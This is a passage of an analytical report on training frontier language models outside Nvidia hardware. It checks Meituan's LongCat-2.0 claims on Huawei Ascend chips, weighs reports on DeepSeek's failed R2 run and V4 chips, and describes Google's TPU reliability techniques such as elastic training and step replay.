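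Meituan gives no starting level for either claim. The Chinese wording of the MFU claim is ambiguous because it literally means an increase *of* 150%, but writers often use it to mean an increase *to* 150%. If LongCat-2.0 ended at an MFU of 30%, it started at 12% on the first reading and 20% on the second. Throughput on a fixed cluster should rise in proportion to MFU, but the 35% throughput gain in the English post matches neither reading.

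The announcement doesn't specify whether the failure rate is per machine, per job or for the whole cluster. If the job had been failing every five to seven minutes, a 70% reduction would lengthen the interval to about 17–23 minutes. If it had been failing once an hour, the new interval would be more than three hours. A reduction of that size is not exceptional; vivo's, for example, was 95%.

### Which chip Meituan used

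Meituan used HCCL, Huawei's communication library, so the chips were almost certainly Huawei Ascends. *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Shuzhi Qianxian, also says the cluster had 50,000 Ascend cards, citing the outlet's own information. Which version of the Ascend Meituan used is disputed.

Cunningham argues that Meituan's accelerators were 910Bs. Meituan wrote that they had much less memory than an H800, which seems to rule out the 910C, with 128 GB, and the 950, with at least 112 GB. Wu supports this reading, describing the chip as one that entered mass production in the second half of 2023, not one of its maker's 2025–2026 models.

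According to xyzlabs, online commenters argued for the 910C by pointing to the speed of the network cards and the 64 GB of memory per die. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* cites an analyst for a third claim, that Meituan used Atlas 950 superpods. This is the least likely, because the 950 has more memory and because a preview of LongCat-2.0 was available in late April 2026, months before Huawei's 950 cloud service went on sale.

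Each of the 910C's two dies has 64 GB of memory, so the memory argument against the 910C fails if Meituan counts each die as a device. The superpods also point to the 910C. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 holds up to 384 of these chips, which is exactly eight in each of 48 machines. Meituan therefore most likely used 910Cs and counted dies, though the production date in Wu's report does support the 910B.

The table shows what each reading implies about computing power. The last column gives the share of peak speed the cluster would need to process a trillion tokens a day, the steady rate Meituan claims to have exceeded.

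| What "50,000 chips" means | Memory per device | Cluster's 16-bit peak (10¹⁸ FLOPs per second) | Share of peak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910Bs | 64 GB | 18.8 | 18% |
| 910C dies (25,000 packages) | 64 GB | 18.8 | 18% |
| 910C packages | 128 GB | 37.6 | 9% |
| 950PRs | 128 GB | 24.3 | 14% |

The dispute over whether Meituan used the 910B or the 910C matters less than whether it counted its chips by package or by die. If it counted packages, its cluster had twice the computing power, and Meituan used half as large a share of it.

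Nugraha noticed that one sentence in Meituan's launch post refers to "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods". At 384 chips each, 10,000 superpods would contain 3.8 million chips, almost five times Huawei's estimated production for 2025. Meituan must have meant tens of thousands of chips arranged in superpods.

### Testing the claim by arithmetic

Pre-training required about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That is a quarter of Llama 3's compute and almost exactly the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

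Cunningham estimates that this took 1.7 million chip-days on 910B-class hardware. The estimate assumes an MFU of 30%, borrowed from Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, and the total implies a goodput of about 61%:

$$\frac{1.0 \times 10^{25}}{376 \times 10^{12} \times 0.30 \times 0.61 \times 86{,}400} \approx 1.7 \text{ million chip-days}$$

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. On 50,000 chips, the run would take 33 or 34 days. With goodput in Cunningham's range of 40–75%, it would take 28 to 52 days.

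Meituan's throughput figure provides a check that doesn't require assuming an MFU. At a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, or 1.75 million chip-days on 50,000 chips. The 35 days also fit Tabbit's summary, which puts pre-training at more than a month.

In the model card, Meituan first described the run as millions of accelerator-hours and later changed this to accelerator-days. By the same arithmetic, only accelerator-days fits Meituan's other figures. Ten million accelerator-hours would occupy 50,000 chips for just over eight days. To finish in that time, 910Bs or single 910C dies would have had to run without interruption at 74% of their peak speed, about the share an H100 reaches when only multiplying large matrices. 910C packages would have needed 37%, which is conceivable for the hardware, but an eight-day run would still contradict Meituan's figures for duration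 and daily throughput.

A trillion tokens a day works out to 67 TFLOP/s per chip, slightly more than the 57 TFLOP/s implied by Huawei's token count for Pangu Ultra MoE. The claimed speed is therefore ordinary for this hardware, which makes it easier to believe. But the agreement between the figures shows only that the account is coherent, since a company could make them agree on purpose.

The figures are also weak evidence of how reliable the chips were. If the rate of a trillion tokens a day includes time lost to failures, and LongCat-2.0 matched the best MFU reported for a large mixture-of-experts model on Ascend chips (34%), goodput needed to be only about 52%. The cluster could have reached that level while failing every six minutes if restarting the whole job took four minutes, or every 15 minutes if it took ten. Those intervals correspond to about 5,000 and 13,000 chip-hours per failure.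 By comparison, Microsoft's accelerators failed once every 5,500 to 7,000 chip-hours early in their life. A developer could complete a run like this on chips far less reliable than Nvidia's, provided it restarted the job quickly after each failure.

Meituan would have to publish its failure rate, goodput and MFU to rule this out. It has not disclosed any of them, nor the exact duration, the chip model, the unit it used to count chips or the cost. It hasn't said how many of its preliminary experiments ran on Nvidia hardware. People at Meituan told Wu that post-training took about as much computing as pre-training, so the 1.7 million chip-days may be only half of what the finished model required.

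Meituan released a successor, LongCat-2.5, on November 2, 2026. It also has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese hardware. Qin (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*, reports a long-context training stage covering several trillion tokens. In one fine-tuning test, Meituan raised throughput per card by 86% over a baseline that used only data parallelism. But Qin describes the model as building on LongCat-2.0, so Meituan may not have completed a second full pre-training run.

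### iFlytek and the cost in time

iFlytek and Huawei began working together on training large models in 2023. Shuzhi Qianxian reports that Huawei assigned several hundred people to the effort, and that more than 1,000 engineers worked at iFlytek's headquarters at the peak. The two companies built a cluster of 10,000 Ascend cards, and iFlytek trained its Spark models on Ascend hardware. In October 2024 iFlytek announced a second cluster, planned for about 30,000 cards, and the first three phases were in full use by June 2026.

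That is a lot of help from a supplier, and few customers could expect as much.

iFlytek has acknowledged that its choice of hardware holds it back. According to Zhao, its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said in June 2026 that the company would keep training on domestic chips despite the "objective limits" of their ecosystem. He expects new versions to come faster and training costs to fall as the hardware improves. Liu also sees a commercial benefit. In April he told investors that companies able to train entirely on domestic platforms would win more government and business customers.

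The technical head of an unnamed AI start-up estimated, when speaking to Wu in late 2025, that training on domestic chips took at least 1.5 times as long as on GPUs, including the time to adapt and validate the software, and that computing costs were more than double. He advised against using the chips without a special reason. This is one person's experience from before LongCat-2.0 appeared, but he had no obvious reason to overstate the chips' performance.

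He and a manager at a large technology company both described pre-training a model on Nvidia's H100s or H800s first, then reproducing it on domestic chips. A developer who does this can truthfully report full-process training on Chinese hardware, because the second run starts from random weights. But the developer already knows from the Nvidia run which design works and what the error curve should look like, so the second run is much less risky. The Nvidia chips remain essential to the programme.

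### Other developers' runs

The table lists runs that developers or the press have reported. A dash means that the accounts here don't give the figure.

| Model | Reported | Parameters | Chips | Stage on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek Spark 3.5 | January 2024 | over 100 billion | Huawei Ascend | Full process |
| Meituan, unreleased | second half of 2024 | 450 billion | 16,000, unnamed | Training, stages unspecified |
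| LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | 560 billion | tens of thousands, unnamed | Training, stages unspecified |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | January 2026 | 8 billion | about 1,000 Moore Threads S5000 | Described as full process |
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | 16 billion | Huawei Ascend | All stages, but partly from existing weights |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | over 50,000, unnamed | Full process |
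| ByteDance Seed-OSS | December 2026 | – | – | Pre-training |

The runs differ less in total computation than their parameter counts suggest. Training Huawei's dense Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about as many as LongCat-2.0. Huawei reported its run, which used 8,192 chips, more than a year earlier. The LongCat-2.0 run was a larger test of synchronizing chips and handling mixture-of-experts layers.

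GLM-Image is an image generator that the Beijing company Zhipu says it trained entirely on Huawei hardware. It combines a nine-billion-parameter model that plans the image with a seven-billion-parameter model that draws it. Zhipu started the planning model from the weights of an earlier language model, GLM-4-9B, so GLM-Image doesn't meet this report's definition of full-process training. Training its 16 billion parameters also takes far fewer chips working in step than training a leading language model.

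The GPU maker Moore Threads trained RoboBrain 2.5, a model for robots, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Shuzhi Qianxian explains that robot models have become a testing ground for domestic chips because the models are small and need much less data. Moore Threads has also reported a run with a 236-billion-parameter model, nearly 30 times the size of RoboBrain. That run is more relevant to frontier training and suggests that Chinese chips other than Huawei's can handle a large language model. How much it shows about reliability depends on its length, because a few days of training would test memory and communication but not whether the cluster can keep going for weeks.

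There is less evidence for the other suppliers. Baidu switched on a cluster of 34,000 of its own Kunlun chips in April 2025 and, according to Shuzhi Qianxian, has used Kunlun chips to train important models such as ERNIE 5.1. The outlet doesn't specify which stages of training used them. A large internet company that buys Cambricon's chips told the same outlet that it uses them to run models but not to train large ones.

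ByteDance's run is the most recent. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts in Race* (2026) reported on December 7 that the company had completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. The article doesn't name the chips or give their number, their speed or the size of the models, so the run can't be compared with Meituan's. The run is interesting because ByteDance also has large Nvidia clusters. ByteDance describes it as preparation for larger-scale training on the next generation of Chinese processors, which suggests that the company regards training on the current generation as practice.

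ByteDance's researchers also estimate that leading overseas laboratories may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens. At the pace claimed for LongCat-2.0, a model with the same number of active parameters would take 200 days to process that many tokens.

China Telecom, which developed Xing 4, is training a trillion-parameter model. Outsiders can learn more from a run announced before it finishes than from one announced afterward, because they will notice if no model appears.

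### Runs that nobody reports

One successful run is enough to prove that a model can be trained on Chinese chips. Meituan has published LongCat-2.0's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can confirm that the model exists and works, but they can't tell from the weights which chips it was trained on. For that, outsiders depend on Meituan, on journalists' sources, and on technical details such as the use of HCCL and the effort spent on saving memory. It would be odd for a company that had used Nvidia chips to invent those details.

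Success stories can't show how often such runs succeed. If three companies each tried to train a large model on domestic chips and two gave up, the public record might contain only the third company's announcement of success. A company can also abandon several attempts and describe only the last. Reported speeds and recovery times probably come from the better periods of a run too.

Developers have reasons to publicize success. An investor told Zhao that companies using domestic hardware can benefit from government support, and every large run on Ascend chips promotes Huawei. Developers get no comparable reward for describing a failure, and doing so could embarrass a supplier whose engineers work in their offices.

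Secrecy can also hide successes. On June 17, 2026, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. By then, LongCat-2.0 had been available under another name for almost two months, and Meituan had been training on Chinese chips for more than two years. The number of announcements can therefore overstate or understate how much training takes place on this hardware.

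Reflection's report on Beam gives the number of restarts, how long each took, and the periods when training went badly. None of the accounts of complete runs on Chinese chips includes a comparable record, which would be much more convincing than another announcement. Even the best-known failure on Ascend hardware, DeepSeek's, became public through press reports rather than from the company.

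## Press reports and leaked testimony about DeepSeek

DeepSeek has disclosed little about training on Huawei's chips. Most public information about it comes from unnamed sources, statements by Huawei and a leak from an investor meeting.

### The failed R2 run

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for its reasoning model R1. That August, Olcott and Wu reported in the Financial Times that the company had tried and failed to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips (*Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, 2025).

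Three people familiar with the matter said that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips, but that training on them ran into persistent technical problems. They said DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference (running a finished model). Two people said that Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but that DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run.

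Only one person called these problems the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. Another said data labelling had also taken longer than expected. R2 was about three months late and still unreleased when the article came out on August 14, but nobody estimated how much of the delay the chips had caused. Neither company responded to the newspaper's questions.

In the article, industry insiders complained of unstable chips, slow connections between them and inferior software, but they were talking about Chinese chips in general, and no source said which fault had stopped R2. Olcott and Wu don't specify the Ascend version, the number of chips or the stage of training. DeepSeek had made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, so the failed run may not have been pre-training.

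Other outlets repeated the story without adding much evidence. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), for example, summarizes the Financial Times. The research firm SemiAnalysis also reported that Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Its report is stronger evidence than a summary, although it may have relied on the same sources as the Financial Times.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have given up on training with Ascend. Liu and Osawa, in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models*, cite three people who said the company would train some models on Huawei chips and still use Nvidia chips for its largest. There is fairly good evidence for the training failure itself, but not for its cause.

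### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash has 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. At the usual estimate of six FLOPs per active parameter per token, pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for Pro, about as many as for LongCat-2.0, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash.

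DeepSeek's description of pre-training covers batch sizes and learning rates but does not name the chips. DeepSeek mentions Ascend when describing a fused kernel that overlaps the experts' computation with their communication. It tested the kernel on Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that the kernel made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, and tasks such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek does not report the kernel's effect on pre-training speed.

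Other details point towards Nvidia. DeepSeek checked its kernels bit for bit against handwritten CUDA code. It describes computing attention gradients, which only training requires, in terms of "SMs", the processing units in Nvidia's GPUs. At launch it published only the CUDA version of the fused kernel. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek released Ascend support for its main software libraries on September 30. The timing of these releases is weak evidence, because DeepSeek could have used private Ascend versions earlier.

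At V4's launch, Huawei announced that its whole line of superpods was "fully adapted" to run the model, the South China Morning Post reported. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei also said its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training. Two days later, another version of the Reuters story, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026), referred to "some of the V4's training process" and no longer mentioned Flash.

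Huawei's original claim was narrower than the later wording suggests. It covered only "part" of the smaller version's training, which could mean fine-tuning or generating attempts, and it came from the chip supplier. DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it had used, according to The Standard (2026). Yet Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascend, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely. Neither DeepSeek's description of pre-training nor Huawei's statement supports either claim.

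The direct claims that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips also come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Companies had allegedly installed the chips in data centres abroad, then dismantled the equipment after inspection and shipped it to China.

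In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model, presumably V4, on Blackwell chips that were probably in Inner Mongolia. According to Arab News, the official would not say how the government knew this. Virginia Business reported that the official also predicted DeepSeek would publicly claim to have used Huawei chips, but at launch the company made no claim either way. The official and The Information's sources may not be independent of each other.

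More evidence came in November from industry sources with no obvious reason to play down Huawei's role. They said that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend chips mainly for inference (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek therefore probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though nobody has proved it. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that a team including Huawei later post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend, but that team started from a model DeepSeek had already trained, so its work doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

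### Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks

In July 2026, a record of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread across the Chinese internet. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* is based on minutes of the meeting, while the newsletter The Low Down translated parts of an unofficial transcript. Liang had not confirmed the minutes or the transcript when these accounts were published.

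The leak is probably genuine. Cunningham cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated that the confidential discussion had become public. Those reactions would be strange if the leak were forged. The individual figures are less certain, because minutes of a real meeting can still be inaccurate.

Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the Huawei chips as Ascend 950s. The accounts don't show how many of the allocated chips had been delivered.

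According to Zhang's minutes, DeepSeek had as much computing power in total as roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Most of its hardware had arrived only in the two months before the meeting, which was probably too late for V4's pre-training. By peak speed, 16,000 Ascend 950s equal about 8,000 to 9,000 H100s, so they could account for almost half the total if Liang included them.

DeepSeek's founder said that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that it bought from Huawei mainly to support domestic hardware. The admission about noncompliant chips is more credible than some of his other remarks, because he had little to gain by inventing it and it fits the reports of smuggled Blackwells.

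Liang's optimism is easier to discount because he was raising money. He reportedly said that TileLang, DeepSeek's language for writing kernels, reduced the company's dependence on CUDA with a performance loss of only 1–2%. He also expected the remaining problems with Huawei's ecosystem to be largely gone within a year, leaving production capacity as the main constraint. ChinaTalk describes his view of training on Huawei chips as cautiously optimistic but lacking specifics, and notes that investors asked about domestic training more than any other topic.

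### Testing the four-to-one ratio

Whether four Ascends equal one Nvidia chip depends on the task. Cunningham compares the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300 and gets a different ratio for each task. The last column below converts these ratios into the number of GB300s that 16,000 Ascends would replace. At Liang's four-to-one ratio, they would replace 4,000.

| Measure | Ascend 950s per GB300 | GB300s equal to 16,000 Ascends |
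|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | 8,000 |
| Peak arithmetic | 4.5–5.1 | 3,100–3,600 |
| Inference | 3–5 | 3,200–5,300 |
| Training | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

The memory ratio applies only to the 950DT. The 950PR has less than half the 950DT's memory bandwidth and about a fifth of a GB300's. Cunningham didn't expect the 950DT until late 2026, so the first chips DeepSeek received were probably 950PRs.

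The inference ratio is closest to Liang's. In a published test, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running V4-Pro would process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day after allowing for downtime and uneven demand, or 190 to 300 million per chip. That gives a ratio of 3.7 to 5.7, though it compares a measurement of Nvidia's chips with an estimate for Huawei's. The true ratio is probably lower, because the test used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia. Cunningham's model puts it at 2.9 to 3.3 for the 950DT.

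The training ratio depends most on assumptions. The difference in peak speed accounts for a factor of about five, and the rest comes from assuming that a GB300 cluster would use about twice as large a share of its peak speed for useful training. For Huawei, Cunningham uses the same MFU (30%) and goodput (40–75%) as in the LongCat-2.0 estimate, which together imply that the chips deliver 12–23% of their peak over a whole run.

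Cunningham doesn't state the matching assumptions for Nvidia, but two of his estimates imply them. He calculates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and that the same number of GB300s could theoretically finish it in around five. Those times imply an average of 113 TFLOP/s for each 950DT and about 1,100 for each GB300, with time lost to failures included in the average.

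This is 44% of the GB300's 16-bit peak. Llama 3, a dense model, reached about 37%. Beam, which ran on GB300s, reached about 14%, or 315–350 TFLOP/s per chip. At Beam's speed, one GB300 would match only about three 950DTs, or six if Reflection calculated MFU from the 8-bit peak.

A ratio of between eight and ten to one therefore compares an excellent Nvidia cluster with a mediocre Ascend one. DeepSeek could plausibly achieve that performance on Nvidia's chips, since it has years of experience with them and trains in 8-bit arithmetic. For an average developer, four to one may be roughly right even for training. The Ascend estimate is equally uncertain because its MFU comes from an older chip.

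Even at Cunningham's speed, 16,000 950DTs could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about two months, so Liang's allocation is large enough for a serious attempt at pre-training if the cluster keeps running. It is far too small for the largest US models, which Liang reportedly believes have about 800 billion active parameters. Training a model that size on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take the same cluster almost three years.

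### Why DeepSeek failed and Meituan succeeded

Newer Huawei chips can't be the main reason Meituan succeeded with LongCat-2.0 in 2026 after DeepSeek reportedly failed in 2025. Meituan most likely used 910Bs or 910Cs, not the newer 950. It had also released LongCat-Flash, reportedly trained on Chinese chips too, within weeks of the Financial Times article.

Preparation probably mattered more. Meituan had been working with domestic chips since 2023. DeepSeek had about four months between R1's release and R2's planned launch, and had to port software written for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also trains in FP8, a number format the 910C doesn't support natively. In the same month as the R2 story, DeepSeek announced that its V3.1 model used a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder. This suggests the company expected better hardware to solve part of the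 problem.

Model design can also make weak hardware easier to use. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a formula for when chips can complete expert communication during computation, so that it adds no time. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link bandwidth is enough for 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic. The chip that Meituan reportedly used has links of 392 gigabytes per second, enough for about 2,400 TFLOP/s, which is several times its peak speed. Slow links inside a superpod therefore need not delay the experts in a model like V4-Pro. The formula does not cover other kinds of communication or the slower network between superpods.

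Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the chips. V4's error jumped suddenly during training, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily, so whenever a jump occurred, the company changed how the model routed inputs to its experts. Some of R2's "technical issues" may have been similar instabilities, which engineers can easily mistake for hardware faults on new chips.

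DeepSeek could also go back to Nvidia chips. A company with that option will abandon a difficult run sooner than one without it, so the same problems could lead to a failure at DeepSeek and a late success elsewhere. Meituan could also have had a similar failure and kept it secret, which may explain part of the contrast.

The evidence suggests that training on Ascend chips was possible in 2025 but took more preparation than DeepSeek had time for. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took a similar view, telling Olcott and Wu that Huawei had "growing pains" and that leading models trained on its chips were "a matter of time".

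DeepSeek may soon try Huawei's chips again. Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) cites several people in the supply chain who said the company plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascend. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the 950. This is only a plan, reported by people whose businesses may benefit from it. If it goes ahead, V5 will be a better comparison with R2 than LongCat-2.0 is, because both models will come from the same developer. But the comparison won't separate the effect of the new chip from the effect of two more years of software work.

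## Developers' accounts of training on TPU, Trainium and AMD chips

Training a leading model doesn't require Nvidia chips, despite DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's Ascend. Google trained both Gemini 1.0 (2023) and Gemini 2.5 (2025) on its own TPUs, which on paper were slower than Huawei's chips.

Google trained the largest Gemini 1.0 model on TPU v4. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists that chip's 16-bit peak as 275 TFLOP/s and its memory as 32 GB. Huawei's 910B has a peak of 376 TFLOP/s and twice the memory. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on TPU v5p, which has a peak of 459 TFLOP/s and 96 GB of memory. Huawei's 910C has 752 TFLOP/s and 128 GB. Developers can therefore train frontier models on modest chips if they have enough of them and can keep them running.

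### Working around a broken machine

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the TPU v4 pod, Google's version of a superpod. It has 4,096 chips in 64 racks, called cubes, of 64 chips each. Electrical links connect the chips within a cube, and 48 optical switches connect the cubes. The switches steer light with tiny mirrors, so software can join any set of healthy cubes into one machine, wherever they are in the building.

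The previous generation had fixed cabling, so a job needed neighbouring chips that were all healthy at once. A job on 1,024 host machines therefore needed each machine to be available 99.9% of the time. Optical switches lower that requirement to 99% because the scheduler can swap one cube for another. The switches and fibre account for less than 5% of a pod's capital cost.

On an average day, 0.08% of the machines in a pod fail, along with 0.005% of the cables and 0.04% of the optical switches. A pod has 1,024 machines with four chips each, so one machine fails about every 29 hours, or every 120,000 chip-hours. The figure for Llama 3 was one failure every 50,000 chip-hours, but that also counts software and network faults.

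A broken switch is rarer but affects every cube. Google's software then routes data around the missing links, which slowed nine test workloads by between 0.5% and 8.6%. Zu and colleagues report 99.98% system availability with these methods. Availability differs from goodput because a job that lost a machine still had to restart from its latest checkpoint.

Swapping cubes also requires spare ones. A pod of Ironwood, the TPU generation Google introduced in 2025, has 144 cubes. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, calculate that at least 130 will be fully working 95% of the time, and at least 125 will be fully working 99% of the time. A developer who wants a long, steady run should therefore plan to use about 90% of the pod. Reflection made a similar allowance when it used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. Google can use the remaining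 cubes for experiments and inference, but the main run's goodput figure doesn't count them.

### Goodput from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.5

Google trained the largest Gemini 1.0 model across several data centres. *Gemini* (2023) explains that saving checkpoints to storage in the usual way would have made high goodput (the share of time spent on useful training) impossible at that scale. Google instead kept several copies of the model's state in memory and recovered from an intact copy after each failure. Goodput on its largest job rose from 85% to 97%, so the share of time lost fell from 15% to 3%.

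For Gemini 2.5, Google used several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, again in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Until then, each interruption had meant waiting ten minutes or more for healthy machines. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method, elastic training, which lets the job continue on fewer chips:

1. A machine fails, and the whole job stalls because the current step can't finish.
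2. A single controlling program, which oversees every chip in the run, drops the slice (a block of TPUs) that contains the faulty machine.
3. The other slices regroup and continue training, with a slightly smaller batch. This takes tens of seconds.
4. The missing slice rejoins the job once it has recovered.

Training runs at about 97% of full speed while the slice is away. If the slice takes an hour to return, the run loses the equivalent of just under two minutes of training. The regrouping time brings the total loss from the failure to two or three minutes, instead of at least ten.

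Google's chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. About half of the remaining 6.6% was spent regrouping, and the other half went to rare cases in which elasticity failed. Regrouping therefore took about two minutes in every hour, which is consistent with two to four pauses of 30 to 60 seconds. If each pause had instead been a ten-minute stop of the whole job, goodput would have been at most 51–72%.

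Jouppi and colleagues compare goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5 with 97% for Gemini 1.0, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The Gemini 1.0 report counts only "useful new steps", whereas about 4.5% of the steps that Gemini 2.5's chips computed were replays, or rollbacks that engineers made while debugging the model. Without those steps, Gemini 2.5's goodput was about 89%, so the larger run wasted a greater share of its time, even with better recovery methods. Google's target for its next training chip, TPU 8t, is more than 97%, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

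Google doesn't disclose how many pods it used, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate per chip. At two interruptions an hour, Google would have needed about 100,000 chips, or 11 pods, to match Llama 3's failure rate per chip. If it used fewer, its TPUs failed more often than Meta's GPUs. Gemini 2.5 was also the first model family trained on the v5p. The high goodput may be due more to fast recovery than to unusually reliable chips.

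### How far elasticity can go

Every regrouping still pauses the whole cluster, so the cluster loses more training time as failures become more frequent. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* for clusters where each chip fails once a year on average. Their alternative divides the chips into groups that train separately and exchange results in the background.

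| Method | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips | Goodput, 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the whole job | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic training | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight separate groups | 98% | 88% | 80% |

One failure per chip per year is one per 8,760 chip-hours, close to the rate for the early-life accelerators in *SIGMA*. At 150,000 chips, the simulated cluster fails every three and a half minutes. A hypothetical cluster of 50,000 early-life chips would fail less often, every five to seven minutes, so elastic training could give it a goodput of around 90%. Restarting the whole job after each failure would give it roughly 12–51%, assuming each restart takes four to ten minutes and each save takes 2.5 seconds, and accounting for repeated work.

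That result depends on regrouping within tens of seconds, which Google can do after years of work on its software. Regrouping would help much less on a new platform where the job hangs for half an hour before anyone knows which machine failed.

In the decoupled version, each group trains its own copy of the model. At every step, the group sends one of 24 fragments of its parameters to a coordinating program, which runs on ordinary processors. The program merges the fragments that have arrived and sends back the result. If one group fails, the others keep training.

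The drawback is that the copies are never exactly the same, which might harm learning. Tests on a five-billion-parameter model found no noticeable harm. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, the model trained in eight groups averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic training. But Douillard and colleagues tested models of at most nine billion parameters and used at most thousands of real chips, so a frontier model could behave differently.

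### Replaying suspicious steps

Elasticity doesn't help with silent data corruption, because the faulty chip keeps running. On earlier runs, Google could spend many hours finding such a chip, and then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupt.

While Gemini 2.5 was training, software monitored the training metrics and immediately reran any suspicious step with the same data and starting weights. Google's training system is deterministic, so healthy chips should produce exactly the same result both times, down to the last bit. Each chip also computed checksums, short numbers that summarize its intermediate results, and the system compared those from the two runs to find the chip whose calculation had changed. It usually identified an intermittently faulty chip within minutes and removed it from the job.

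Google's system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption, or about one corrupt step in 6,700. Assuming ten seconds a step, Google would have caught one every 18 or 19 hours. For Gemini 1.0, it had expected one every week or two. The difference could come from a larger cluster, less reliable chips or better detection.

This method checks only steps whose metrics look wrong, and it can miss a permanent defect, which may give the same wrong answer twice. Ironwood's hardware partly closes both gaps. Its matrix units can test themselves before installation and while in service. In its vector unit, a small circuit repeats randomly chosen operations in otherwise idle time slots. Each repeat runs on a neighbouring part of the unit, so even a permanent defect should show up as a mismatch. Jouppi and colleagues report that this checking does not reduce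 speed and has found faulty chips that passed every other test.

Nvidia's chips have the same problem. Tyagi and colleagues note that Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the interruptions to Llama 3.

### Speed on TPUs

Google has not published an MFU for Gemini, but its engineers have measured it for a small open model. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained a seven-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on GPUs. MFU was 44.5% on Ironwood in the main stage, which used 5.9 trillion tokens, and 57.4% on TPU v5p in a later stage.

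If both figures use the 16-bit peak, an Ironwood chip delivered about 1,030 TFLOP/s and a v5p about 263. In the test by Huawei and Zhejiang University, a 910C delivered 339 TFLOP/s on a dense model of similar size. That test was short and used only 64 chips, so it somewhat overstates the speed the 910C would reach in a longer, larger run. Even so, these figures give no sign that Google's chips before Ironwood owed their success to raw speed.

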